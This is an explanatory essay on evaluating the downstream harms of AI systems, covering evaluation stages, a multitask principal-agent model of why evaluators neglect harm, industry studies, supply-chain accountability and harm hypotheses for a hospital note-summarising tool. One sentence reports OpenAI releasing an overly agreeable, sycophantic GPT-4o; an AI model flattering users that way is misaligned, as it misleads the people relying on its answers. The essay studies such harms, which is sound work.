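# Assessing the downstream harms of AI systems, and giving evaluation teams reasons to look for them

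## What downstream harm is and why good test results can miss it

Downstream harm is harm to people that results from an AI system's use after testing. It is often delayed or indirect, and it can affect people who have never used the system. To assess it, an evaluator has to find out whose lives the system's outputs change and how, which is different from checking that the outputs are correct.

In an invented example, a benefits office checks 1,000 claims for fraud every month and holds each payment for three weeks during the check. Caseworkers used to pick the claims, and about 150 in every 1,000 turned out to be fraudulent. The office then buys a model that ranks claims by risk. On old claims whose outcome the office already knows, 400 in every 1,000 that the model picks are fraudulent. At that rate, the number of honest people checked each month falls from 850 to 600. But the honest people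 checked under the old system were mostly different each month. The model gives high scores to anyone with irregular wages and frequent changes of address, and because those facts stay on file, it picks much the same households every month. By spring, some of these people, who have never seen the model and mostly don't know it exists, have had four late payments and owe rent.

The office's arithmetic was correct, but it relied on an immediate metric, a measure available within hours or days of a test, such as accuracy, a thumbs-up or a return visit. That metric was also a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one cares about. The office cares about paying the right people on time, and the share of frauds among checked claims measures only part of that. The system's users are the caseworkers, but the affected people, meaning everyone whose life its outputs change whether or not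 they use it, include every claimant.

Real offices report success in much the same way. US Customs and Border Protection runs a system that picks out travellers and cargo as possible threats. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) examines the performance measures that the Department of Homeland Security files for this system, including uptime, the number of shipments examined, the dollar value of narcotics seized and the number of travellers denied boarding. The department exceeded its target on every one. None of the measures counts false positives, so the filing doesn't show how many travellers the system flagged wrongly.

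### Four ways past a test

The simplest reason a test can miss harm is that the harm appears after the test ends. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of social isolation, which may appear only after frequent use, and between sessions rather than during them. To detect slow effects, a team can keep a long-term holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for months. Or it can use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that predicts a later one, as a first missed rent payment might predict an eviction.

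Harm can also fall on people who don't use the system, so nobody thinks to ask them about it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a child-welfare model in a Latin American country. The model scores 3.9 million children on 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Their organisation, Eticas, audited it and found that it worked in practice as a poverty detector and often scored children who had no record in its training data. A satisfaction survey of the system's users would not reach these children. Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, but the full report has never been published and the published account does not name the country, so outsiders cannot check the findings.

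Tests can miss harms that are rare. Suppose a system does serious harm once in 10,000 uses. A test of 2,000 cases then has about an 82% chance of containing no such event, so a team that sees none has learned little. At a million uses a month, the same system harms about 100 people a month. Tests can also miss an effect that is tiny for each person but spread over millions, since no single conversation looks bad.

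In the last route, the harm comes from how people use the model's answers, not from the answers themselves. The best evidence is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had a chatbot to help them, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots.

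In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of cases, but people often left it out of their final answer. The participants were acting out an illness they did not have, and the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all well behind those in use at the end of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems. The finding about method is harder to dismiss. Scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the same model on the same topics, and tests with simulated users only weakly predicted the results with real people.

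### What each stage of evaluation can see

Before release, developers usually run an offline evaluation, expert testing and an A/B test. Afterwards, they monitor the system in use. The newsletter Interconnects describes OpenAI's version of the three pre-release steps, along with separate safety evaluations for high-risk domains.

An offline evaluation runs on stored prompts or data, without real users. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Offline evaluations can show how often outputs match known answers, whether a new version beats the old one, and whether errors cluster in one group, provided the data record who belongs to which group. They don't measure what people do with the outputs. Gaps in the data also affect the results. The benefits office knows the truth only about claims that someone chose to check, so the model's score partly measures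 agreement with the caseworkers' past habits.

In expert testing, people who know the field try the system by hand. One form is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Experts can notice things that nobody wrote a test for. For example, a fraud investigator who reads the fifty top-ranked claims may well see that half come from seasonal workers. But a few experts testing for a few days cannot tell how often a problem occurs, and they do not use the system the way a tired caseworker does at the end of the week.

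An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups can show cause, which none of the other usual stages can do. The test can still miss harms because of how teams set it up. They tend to run it for a short time and measure engagement and ratings, and they randomise users. In the benefits office, those users would be caseworkers, so the test would show whether caseworkers with the model work faster and like it, but not what happened to the claimants' rent. A better design would randomise claims and track what happens to the claimants.

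User approval is a weak guide even to what the organisation itself wants. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a generative AI tool in Colorado's benefits administration, where reviewers gave the tool good feedback but it did not save them the time the trial's designers had expected. OpenAI also saw good offline results and user approval before it released an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, according to its *expanding on sycophancy*.

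Monitoring after release covers real use at full scale, so rare and slow harms have a chance to appear. It has two weaknesses. Without a comparison group, the office cannot tell whether arrears would have risen anyway, so a long-term holdout is worth the trouble. The logs also record what users do, so they miss a claimant whose payment is late. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that clicks, retention and task completion show whether a system meets the goals of whoever deployed it.

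A team can build some protection into any of these stages. A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse while the team improves another metric. The office could have tracked how many honest households it checked more than twice in six months. A team can also make a test a blocking evaluation, which stops a release if the system fails, or it can just record the result. The developer's own tests are first-party evaluation, and tests by anyone else, including the office that buys the system, are third-party evaluation. An impact assessment, written before a decision, describes whom a system may affect and how. Companies do much of this under the name "responsible AI", which covers work on fairness, safety, transparency and related harms.

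Ho and colleagues rate seven methods by what they can establish:

| Method | Usual stage | Shows cause? | Period covered | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Before release | No | Short | Narrow |
| Red teaming | Before release | No | Short | Medium |
| Impact assessment | Before development | No | Medium | Broad |
| Audit | After release | No | Long | Broad |
| Pilot or randomised trial | During a controlled rollout | Yes | Medium | Broad |
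| Quality assurance | After release | No | Long | Medium |
| Performance measurement | After release | No | Long | Medium |

The ratings are coarse. An impact assessment is rated "broad" for the range of effects it covers, though it is done before there is anything to observe. The "yes" for pilots applies only to pilots with a control group, which the article's account of causal inference requires.

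### Testing the model, its use and its effects

The stages describe when a team tests. The usual way to describe what it tests comes from Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who drew on older work in safety engineering to divide evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Their worked example is misinformation. A capability test measures how often a model produces false statements. Finding out whether anyone believes them requires a study with people, because belief depends on the reader, the setting and whether the product labels its content clearly. Finding out whether public trust in the news declines requires research on a society, or at least a sector, because trust depends on things outside the product, such as fact-checking institutions.

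A team can study the layers in any order. It can study the economic effects of a comparable technology before it has trained anything, and it can go on testing capabilities years after release. The layers differ in how much of the surrounding world the test includes. Weidinger and colleagues treat a capability result as a proxy for downstream harm, useful as an early sign but not enough to judge whether a system will cause harm.

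Later work keeps this division but draws the boundaries differently. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the levels of model, system and society, and its middle level includes how an organisation's staff turn outputs into hiring or lending decisions. That version fits the benefits office better, because the claimant never interacts with the AI system. Under either scheme, existing measures are spread unevenly across the levels. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviewed existing measures for AI ethics and found that 25.4% assess the interaction between user and output.

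Vishwarupe and colleagues explain the need for separate levels with the formula B = f(M, S, C). B is deployed behaviour, M is the model, S is everything built around it (instructions, memory, search, interface, tools), and C is the setting, including who uses the system and who supervises. A test of M alone can determine B only if S and C are fixed or make no difference. They give the example of two hospital tools that would get the same score on any test of the model, because both are built on the same one. One tool answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medications and allergies.

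Their experiment suggests that a given safeguard does not improve every model by the same amount, so evaluators cannot rely on a standard correction. They gave three models the same instruction to help users check answers. Coders who did not know which set-up they were reading then rated the transcripts from 0 to 2 on how well the models helped users do this. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. The experiment did not measure harm to anyone, but the ratings suggest that evaluators have to test the combination of model and safeguard that people will actually use.

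### The argument for tests with real use, and the reply

*Reality Check*, a position paper by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), makes the most direct case against relying on model tests. It sorts effects by order. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as an accurate answer or a toxic one. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of people using the system, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. A benchmark feeds a model fixed inputs, usually one at a time, and scores the outputs. Second-order effects consist of what people do next, and no people take part in a benchmark, so more benchmarks of the same kind, however good, would leave these effects unmeasured.

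The paper also calls for field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks under partly controlled conditions while researchers record what they do. Field testing can happen before release, so the important distinction is whether a test involves people, which only loosely matches whether it takes place before or after launch. The US standards agency NIST has tried something similar in a small pilot. Ho and colleagues report that 51 red teamers and 19 field testers tried seven applications, and expert annotators judged the results separately. For one application, the field testers rated the risk of invalid output at 5.00 out of 10 and the annotators rated it at 3.58. For another, the annotators saw more risk than the red teamers did. With so few testers, some of these differences may be noise, but they are a reason not to use testers' ratings as a substitute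 for annotators' ratings, or the reverse.

Defenders of model tests rightly point out that these tests are cheap, that anyone can repeat them, and that they allow comparison between laboratories. Evaluators can also run them before anyone is exposed to the system, whereas even a careful field test exposes people to it. Weidinger and colleagues add that early results can still change a design, and that fixing a hazard tends to become much more expensive as a system ages. Schwartz and colleagues concede that work with people is widely seen as slow and expensive, and that feedback from thousands of testers does not automatically produce knowledge about a society.

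Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that the field has sacrificed validity for comparability, and that the difficulty of testing interactions is a reason to design better protocols. Some researchers are now trying to achieve both. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) aims to measure effects on people through model behaviour. It acknowledges that outcomes depend on the user, the context and the course of the interaction, and that evaluators must ultimately link the behaviours to validated human outcomes.

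Critics usually underrate this reply, but it supports one use of model tests much better than another. A bad result is a strong reason to stop, because a model that fails on stored data is unlikely to do better among real people, while a good result is only a weak reason to go ahead. The benefits office could have run its model over twelve consecutive months of old claims and counted how often each household was flagged. This would have taken an afternoon, delayed no payments, and revealed the repeated checks before they began. But it could not have shown whether households borrow, fall behind on rent or give up the claim when the money stops. The office would have had to talk to claimants to learn that.

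## Why evaluation teams look away from later harm

The benefits office could have discovered in an afternoon that it was checking the same households repeatedly, but even careful, honest staff might never have looked. Suppose the manager reports one figure each month, the share of checked claims that turn out to be fraudulent. Spending an hour on improving the ranking raises that figure, while spending it on studying the households that the model keeps picking does not. If the office then spares some of those households further checks, the figure may even fall. An economic model of jobs like this one predicts much of what people in AI companies have told researchers about their work.

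### A job with one measured task and one unmeasured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some can be measured. Their example is the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The same model fits an evaluator at an AI company who divides the week between improving an immediate metric and tracing downstream harm, which nobody scores.

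The company observes x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random noise in the metric, and pays her β + αx. Here β is her base pay and α is the bonus for each unit of measured result. Her work also has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), which is the strain of it minus whatever satisfaction she takes in it, expressed in money. She chooses the hours that make this sum as large as possible:

β + αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The last term is her loss from having an uncertain income. It grows with the variance of the noise, σ², and with her dislike of risk, r, but her hours don't affect it. So she adds hours of measured work until the cost to her of one more hour, C₁, equals α, and hours of harm work until the corresponding cost, C₂, is zero.

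What the bonus does to t₂ depends on whether the two tasks compete. They usually do, since both draw on the same week and the same attention. An invented cost function with that property is:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 24t₁ − 24t₂

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task more tiring than the last, and the product term makes each task harder the more time she spends on the other. The last two terms mean she likes both kinds of work and would do some of each without a bonus. Solving the two conditions gives t₁ = 16 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 16 − 2α/3. Every extra dollar of bonus therefore adds 80 minutes of measured work and takes away 40 minutes of harm work. Her total hours also rise, from 32 with no bonus to 40 at $12, so a manager who looks only at effort would think the scheme was working.

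The table shows her weekly hours on measured work and harm work, in that order, for three attitudes to the harm work. The last 24 in the cost function becomes 30 for the second attitude and 0 for the third.

| Bonus per measured hour | Likes both equally | Cares more about harm | Doesn't care about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 16 and 16 | 12 and 24 | 24 and 0 |
| $6 | 24 and 12 | 20 and 20 | 30 and 0 |
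| $12 | 32 and 8 | 28 and 16 | 36 and 0 |

An evaluator who doesn't care about harm never looks for it, with or without a bonus. The other two spend a good deal of time looking for harm without being paid extra for it, and each dollar of bonus takes 40 minutes away from that work, however much they care. Conscientious staff therefore give a company more of this work to lose, but they don't protect it from a badly chosen bonus. Caring solves the problem completely only if the worker wants exactly what the employer wants, and in that case the best bonus is zero, as Holmstrom and Milgrom point out.

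For other cases they derive the bonus that makes the two sides best off together, provided the worker does some of each task:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more hour of each task is worth to the company. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much an hour of one makes the other more tiring. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is ½. Suppose the metric has no noise and an hour of measured work is worth $24. If an hour of harm work is also worth $24, the best bonus is $12. If an hour of harm work is worth $48, the best bonus is zero, even with a perfect metric. Noise in the metric reduces any positive bonus.

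The result is starker when the worker cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them between tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then leads her to spend all her time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, a fixed wage is best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can gain by splitting the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest. A separate responsible AI team looks like that solution, but it works only if the team controls enough time and resources to do its job.

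The evidence offered for the model comes from sales and fast food. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when it was hard to measure what each person sold. Fast-food chains let franchise holders keep at least 90% of sales, but typically paid the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus.

In all these cases the employer wanted the unmeasured work. That may not hold for downstream harm. B₂ is the second task's value to the company, and harm to a claimant who has never seen the model may cost the company nothing. If B₂ is zero, the formula sets the bonus at the full $24, and the evaluator in the first column spends 48 hours on the metric and none on harm. Evaluators may therefore neglect harm either because the company would like the work done but cannot measure it, or because the company doesn't much want it done.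 Better measures would help mainly in the first case.

### What people in the industry report

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who did some responsible AI work (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2021). Fourteen of them worked on it alone, and eleven volunteered time outside their official jobs. Most of the organisations acted only after press coverage or pressure from regulators. One interviewee said that raising unfairness at work led to the question "Whose job is this?" Others got attention by asking in meetings what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out.

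The interviewees' accounts of how their employers measured success closely match the model. Product teams counted clicks, new users and churn, the rate at which customers leave. People doing responsible AI work had to translate it into those terms, and one said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Teams on short timetables did not consider measures of long-term outcomes. In effect, the volunteers were evaluators who liked both tasks, and their employers got the harm work free. Some interviewees described stress related to the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, though we cannot tell from the study whether they left because of the work. The researchers found interviewees partly through other interviewees, and 21 of the 26 lived in the United States, so the proportions describe a group of committed people and not the industry.

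In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build or manage AI systems in companies. They searched for work published from 2018 to August 2025, and the earliest studies they found date from 2019. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 studies, workshops in 26, and controlled experiments in only two.

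More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. As a result, companies assign engineers to core model development first, which leaves few people to test for fairness or study users. Specialist roles in responsible AI often lack job security. The people in them take on work beyond their formal duties to keep projects going, and many studies link this to burnout. Some of their colleagues choose other projects because they have more resources.

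In many of the studies, the people evaluating harm also had to work within deadlines and budgets that the product or model team had already set. Participants in two recent studies said this left time only for surface-level bias checks. Managers often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Putting harm evaluation in a separate team is therefore not enough if the team with the measured task still decides how long the evaluation may take.

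Practitioners also told researchers that they feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Under the two-task model, this could happen because a company that wants to show progress on harm can easily count completed forms. Filling in forms then becomes the measured task, while finding out what happened to people remains unmeasured. Deng and colleagues found that some companies now include good documentation of evaluations in employees' performance targets. This is a gain, because it has kept people doing laborious work that used to go unrewarded. But such a target gives employees a reason to document the team's existing tests thoroughly, and no new reason to look for harms that those tests miss.

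Start-ups have a harder time looking for harm than large companies do. Participants in one study of small businesses knew they ought to check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little capacity to do so, and they had no dedicated team to take on the work. A firm with eight people and six months of funding may be unable to fund these checks, whereas a large company that neglects harm may be choosing to spend its money elsewhere. A lack of money does not make the harm any less serious for the people affected.

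Lack of knowledge is a separate barrier, which more than 120 papers also mention. Some practitioners using fairness toolkits ran every available metric without understanding what each one meant, then used selected results to argue that the model was fair. Others removed sex from the data and assumed that this dealt with bias. Most of the tools evaluate a model's outputs, which directs attention to what is immediate and measurable. The outsiders companies consult most often are users, experts in the field and data labellers, not people who are affected by a system but never use it.

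#### What has changed since 2019

The review also finds substantial progress. Before about 2022, developers who tested for fairness often did so by chance or after a public embarrassment. One early study found organisations telling staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. Studies since 2023 describe regular testing procedures, specialist jobs and internal review committees, and many practitioners already use toolkits that earlier participants had never heard of. Much of this evidence compares different people at different companies, so some of the apparent change may come from who took part. One researcher avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They said their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

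Since the 2019 interviews, this work has moved from volunteers towards paid specialists and from improvised checks towards routine ones, but its priority has changed much less. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still report that speed and profit take precedence over it. Deng and colleagues list several arguments that practitioners use to win support, including customer demand and regulation, which suggests that the importance of the harm is rarely enough to win it.

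The 120 papers are studies that mention the problem, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies have it. Many of the interviewees work in responsible AI, and people tend to think their own department deserves more money. But the finding recurs over six years and across many kinds of job, including engineers and managers with no specialist role. The larger gap is in who took part, since most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, only nine include participants from Asia, and Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places researchers still need to study.

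### What developers publish about their own models

Published documents are a check on what people say in interviews. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them written entirely by third parties. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

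The researchers scored each subject from 0 to 3 for detail. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 if it merely said, for example, that the developer checked for bias, 2 if it gave a benchmark score with little explanation, and 3 if it gave a result with enough detail for a reader to understand it. First-party evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64. Among the developers that the researchers selected to illustrate their results, Google's own release reports had the highest average, at 1.30. OpenAI's averaged 0.74, Anthropic's 0.51 and Mistral's 0.32.

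The researchers' selection method exaggerates the gap. They found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each subject, and they kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A paper about bias will describe its bias tests in detail, whereas a developer's report loses points for every subject it leaves out. The scores also measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, and a developer may run tests that it never publishes. Even without the comparison, the low first-party average shows that a typical report mentions a typical subject only vaguely, if at all.

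The seven subjects are things a developer can often assess before anyone has built a product on the model, so none of them is downstream harm in the full sense. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and employment because those depend on how people use a model. Developers publish little even about the seven subjects, so they are probably not doing careful unpublished work on effects that take months to appear among people they have never met.

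The scores over time help separate the two explanations that the economic model left open. Reporting on environmental impact averaged 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. Each quarter's average covers a different mix of developers, but reporting also declined within single companies. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release. The average score for bias reporting fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter.

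Developers had already shown that they could produce environmental figures, so difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the gaps in environmental reporting well. One developer told the researchers that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Another said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate. Difficulty better explains why only 8% of first-party reports mention the labour of data workers, since there are few accepted methods for assessing it. Developers cover sensitive content most consistently. Interviewees said that it is easier to define and measure than the other subjects, and that business customers worry about what toxic output would do to their reputation.

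The researchers held ten interviews with people at for-profit and non-profit developers, too few to show how common any view is. One participant said an evaluation often gets run only if the results "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." An evaluation of harm to people who aren't customers meets the first two conditions only by accident.

### Harm as another team's job

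The evidence so far concerns single organisations, but most AI products pass through several, and a harm can go unexamined even when each does its own part properly. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but they nearly always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team.

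Participants' reasons depended on where they worked in the chain. A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models could think of no worrying uses beyond the misuses common to all machine learning. One participant compared such work to building a machine that makes pipes, since the builder can't stop a customer from turning the pipes into gun barrels.

Further along the chain, an engineer had built translation demos from open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the parts because he hadn't written them. He left any bias in the translations to whoever used his work next, because he expected an engineer in that field to know about it. He thought final responsibility lay with the client. Near the end of the chain, the technical lead of a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.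 His company was changing its procedures to keep him out of customer conversations altogether.

Widder and Nafus trace this neglect of later harm to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without understanding the others. It has been normal since the 1970s because nobody could build a large system otherwise. But engineers who have learned to ignore the inside of other people's code can easily come to ignore the people at the far end of the chain too. In *Thinking Upstream*, Widder and Wong (2023) describe how developers early in the chain think their work is too general to need ethical scrutiny, while those later on feel unable to fix the problems they inherit.

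In the benefits office example, the vendor could test the ranking on old claims without knowing whether claimants could pay their rent. The office could assume that a vendor selling to governments had tested for harm. The team that holds the payments could accept the list of names without checking it. Each could truthfully say it had done its job. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

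Better communication would solve only part of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that finally uses a system may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep what it knows to itself, probably for commercial reasons. The supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when somebody combines several suppliers' parts and uses them. The repeated checks are an example of the third. A stable ranking and a single hold are each harmless, but together they stop the same family's money again and again, which only someone who examined the whole arrangement could have found.

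The engineers are right that the maker of a general tool cannot predict every use of it, and Widder and Nafus criticise ethics checklists that presume engineers can see and control a whole system. They would instead hold people responsible for what they can see from their own position and for their working relationships. The pipe-maker may well meet this more reasonable demand, but the translation engineer does not. He knew that the output could be biased and that his audience cared mostly about performance figures, and he relied on the next engineer to know the rest. He could have passed on the known problem in writing without having to predict how the system would be used.

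Departments can also leave later harm for one another to deal with. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of conditions that prevent accountability for AI, includes responsibility shared among so many teams and levels of an organisation that nobody has to answer for the outcome. Industry research laboratories are an example. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers with experience of such laboratories, at 12 companies, in the summer of 2023. Many believed that their research affected people only when it became part of a product. They often couldn't find out when or how a product team would use it, and had little say in this, so they left the question of harm to the product team, which, by the accounts in the 2026 review, has a launch date to meet.

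The study gives three other reasons why researchers avoid the question. Their organisations value innovation and speed, they disagree about what societal impact means and some misunderstand it, and they lack the infrastructure that would help them assess it. Many researchers already deal with ethics boards, but these boards protect study participants and deliberately leave aside what a study's findings might later do to society.

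One study's recruitment problems support the point about time. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan designed a template for assessing societal impact and wanted full-time researchers to try it for a week on a current project. Some feared that rivals would learn of unpublished work, and others hesitated to commit the time, so 15 interns tried it instead. All three also worked on the 2026 review, so the two sources are less independent than they look, but several years earlier Rakova and colleagues had described the same uncertainty about whose job it was.

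### How to recognise each cause

A harm evaluation can be missing for any of these reasons, and they are hard to tell apart from outside the team. The signs below are inferences from the studies, so a match is only a reason to ask further questions.

| Cause | Sign for someone inside | Sign for someone outside |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards depend on the immediate metric | Promotion cases cite launches and metric gains, and nobody can name a colleague who advanced by finding a harm | Announcements give scores and user numbers but no figure for affected people who aren't users |
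| The company places little value on avoiding the harm | Staff know how to run the evaluation, and managers ask which product it would help | Reports on earlier models include the evaluation and later ones drop it |
| Nobody knows how to measure the harm | The team runs whatever its toolkit offers and can't explain the choice | The developer and its rivals all mention the subject vaguely and give no results |
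| Too few people or too little time | Evaluators receive the system after managers have fixed the launch date, or the work depends on one volunteer | The evaluation covers only quick tests of outputs, or appears well after release |
| Box-ticking | Nobody can name a decision that a completed assessment changed | Assessments of different products use the same wording and record no changes to the design |
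| Responsibility lost between suppliers | Each team, when asked who checks for a given harm, names another | The supplier's documents leave the matter to the customer, and the customer's documents cite the supplier's tests |
| Research cut off from products | Researchers can't say which products use their work | Papers describe possible harms only in general terms, although the company already sells a related product |

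The second and third rows are the easiest to confuse, and past reports are the best way to tell them apart. If the developer has published the evaluation before, or a competitor of similar size publishes it now, then a missing method isn't the explanation. Someone inside can also ask for something small, such as the benefits office's afternoon with its old claims. A manager who wants the answer but can't spare anyone needs more staff. If the manager can spare someone and still says no, extra staff would probably be assigned to improving the ranking.

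## Working out who will be affected and how

Once a manager gives an evaluator time to look for harms, the evaluator has to break the question "Could this system hurt anyone?" into harm hypotheses, because it is too vague to test. A harm hypothesis states who will be harmed, through what chain of events and how soon, precisely enough that an observation could confirm or refute it. For example, the benefits office could have written that its model would pick the same households month after month, and that some of them would owe rent by spring. Anyone could have checked this by looking at the payment records and phoning the households.

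A tool that summarises patients' notes for doctors is a good system to practise on, because researchers have already recorded many of the mistakes such tools make. Suppose a hospital is about to buy one.

### From a list of people to a hypothesis

The evaluator starts by listing people in five groups: users, people the system helps users make decisions about, bystanders, workers and communities. At the hospital, the users are doctors, and they make decisions about patients. Bystanders include relatives whose illnesses appear in the notes. Workers include pharmacists and nurses, who work longer days if they have more mistakes to correct. Communities are groups that the tool might serve worse than others, such as patients who needed an interpreter and so have less detailed notes.

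An AI system can affect people who never use it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed somebody who had not been using the system. Dramatic events are more likely to be reported publicly, so the proportion may be different in a hospital. An evaluation team can look for these other people by tracing the data and listing everyone the notes mention, everyone who reads the summary, and everyone who acts on what those readers decide.

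For each person, the evaluator then traces a path from the output, through someone's action, to a consequence. The action matters because a bad summary usually hurts a patient only when someone relies on it. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives a hypothetical case. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department types a patient's symptoms into a chatbot, which ranks muscle pain and anxiety as the most likely causes. The doctor delays the blood test for heart damage, and the patient gets a late diagnosis of a heart attack.

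Mistakes in real tools suggest where paths to harm begin. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries of recent patients' notes. The doctors often praised the summaries, but 46 comments were about missing information and only five about invented or wrong information. One of the five was about a summary that called a narrowed heart valve "moderate" when the cardiology note had described it as "severe".

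That tool ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could process only a few notes at a time, and that limit should cause fewer omissions in newer tools. But the tool also left out facts from notes it had processed, and newer models still drop small words that matter. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) substituted terms in radiology reports and checked whether the summaries changed to match. With the word "suspicious", the summaries failed this check in 24 of 46 cases for GPT-5-mini and 27 of 46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

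A path can also start before the model runs. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, asked staff at a London hospital to rate summaries that their company's product writes for cancer clinicians. When raters complained of medication errors, the developers found that the model had never received the medication data. Complaints about outdated information arose because the summaries didn't state which dates they covered. A path can also be longer than it first appears. If a doctor copies a mistake into the patient's record, the next summary may repeat it. The evaluator should also trace at least one path that starts from a correct output. For example, a doctor who has read fifty good summaries may stop opening the notes.

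The next step is to estimate how long each harm will take to appear, how severe it will be and whether anyone can reverse it. Rough categories are enough, such as days, months or years for the delay. The team can use the delay to decide how long to watch for the harm. If a harm is slow and irreversible, the team needs an early sign of it, because once the harm appears it will be too late to prevent.

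When a harm depends on several steps, it helps to estimate the rough chance of each one. Suppose the hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day, and 20 of them omit a medicine that matters. If doctors miss one omission in ten, and one in twenty of those misses leads to a prescription that clashes with the omitted medicine, there will be about 36 such prescriptions a year. These figures are invented, but they show why the hospital should first find out how often doctors miss omissions. If doctors come to trust the tool and miss half of them, the total rises to about 180 a year, even though the summaries are no worse.

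Finally, the evaluator writes each path as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "The tool may make mistakes" is no use, because nothing could refute it. The sentence needs a comparison, here with wards that don't have the tool yet. The team should also decide beforehand how big a difference would worry it, as Bogen (2025) recommends in *Assessing AI*. Otherwise the team could easily explain away whatever it finds.

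| Harm hypothesis | Observable sign, compared with wards without the tool | Expected delay | Severity, and whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary omits a current medicine, the doctor doesn't open the notes, and the patient gets a drug that clashes with it | Pharmacists catch more clashing prescriptions per 1,000 | Hours to days | Can be fatal; reversible if a pharmacist catches it in time |
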